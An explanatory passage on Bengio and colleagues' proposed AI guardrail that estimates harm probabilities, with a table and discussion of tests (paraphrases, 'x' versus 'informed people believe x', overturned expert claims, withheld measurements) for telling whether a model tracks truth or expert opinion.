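"Harm" is harder to replace with something measurable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no formula captures what it means in human affairs. The model would consider several interpretations, so a disputed case would get a probability far from 0 and 1, and the guardrail would probably reject the action. He said in his talk that society should decide what is right and wrong, preferably democratically. The model would then estimate whether an action violates the limits people have set.

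### Tests that could tell truth from opinion

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the model answers consistently across paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions. They also propose *minimal pairs*, questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about someone making it. The table compares these with tests on overturned claims and withheld measurements.

| Test | If the variable tracks truth | If it tracks informed opinion |
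|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and translations | Equal probabilities | Equal probabilities |
| A claim and its negation | Probabilities add up to 1 | Probabilities add up to 1, if opinion is coherent |
| "x" and "someone said x" | Often different | Often different |
| "x" and "informed people believe x" | Different when experts may share an error | Nearly equal |
| Claims on which experts were later proved wrong | Some doubt, in line with the experts' record | Near certainty |
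| Measurements withheld from training | Well calibrated if the evidence is good | Overconfident where experts share errors |

Comparing "x" with "someone said x" tests whether the model distinguishes a claim from the act of making it. But a variable that tracks informed opinion rather than truth would pass this test easily, because individuals often disagree with experts. Replacing "someone said x" with "informed people believe x" makes the test much harder to pass.

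To test the model on claims that experts later abandoned, researchers would have to train it only on records from before the discovery that overturned them, since later texts give away the answer. They should also include claims that turned out to be right, or a model that always doubts experts will score well. Even a variable that tracks truth will sometimes be wrong, because the evidence available at the time may have been misleading. Researchers should judge the model by how well its probabilities match the share of claims that held up.

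A fairly small set could be enough. Suppose the experts were unanimous on 100 independent claims and wrong about ten. A model that gave each claim 90% would assign the actual outcomes a probability nearly two million times higher than one that gave each 99%.

Researchers could make the same comparison without relying on history by withholding measurements. For example, they could train a model on what doctors said about a set of treatments, leave out the trial results and then ask it to predict those results. Ideally, they would withhold the measurements for whole subjects, because the variable might track truth where measurements are common and opinion where they are rare. Motives and other private matters may have no measurements to withhold. For these, researchers could instead build an artificial world in which they set the facts, the experts' shared errors and the reports. They could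 then vary how many subjects have measurements to see how far a meaning learned in one subject carries over to others.
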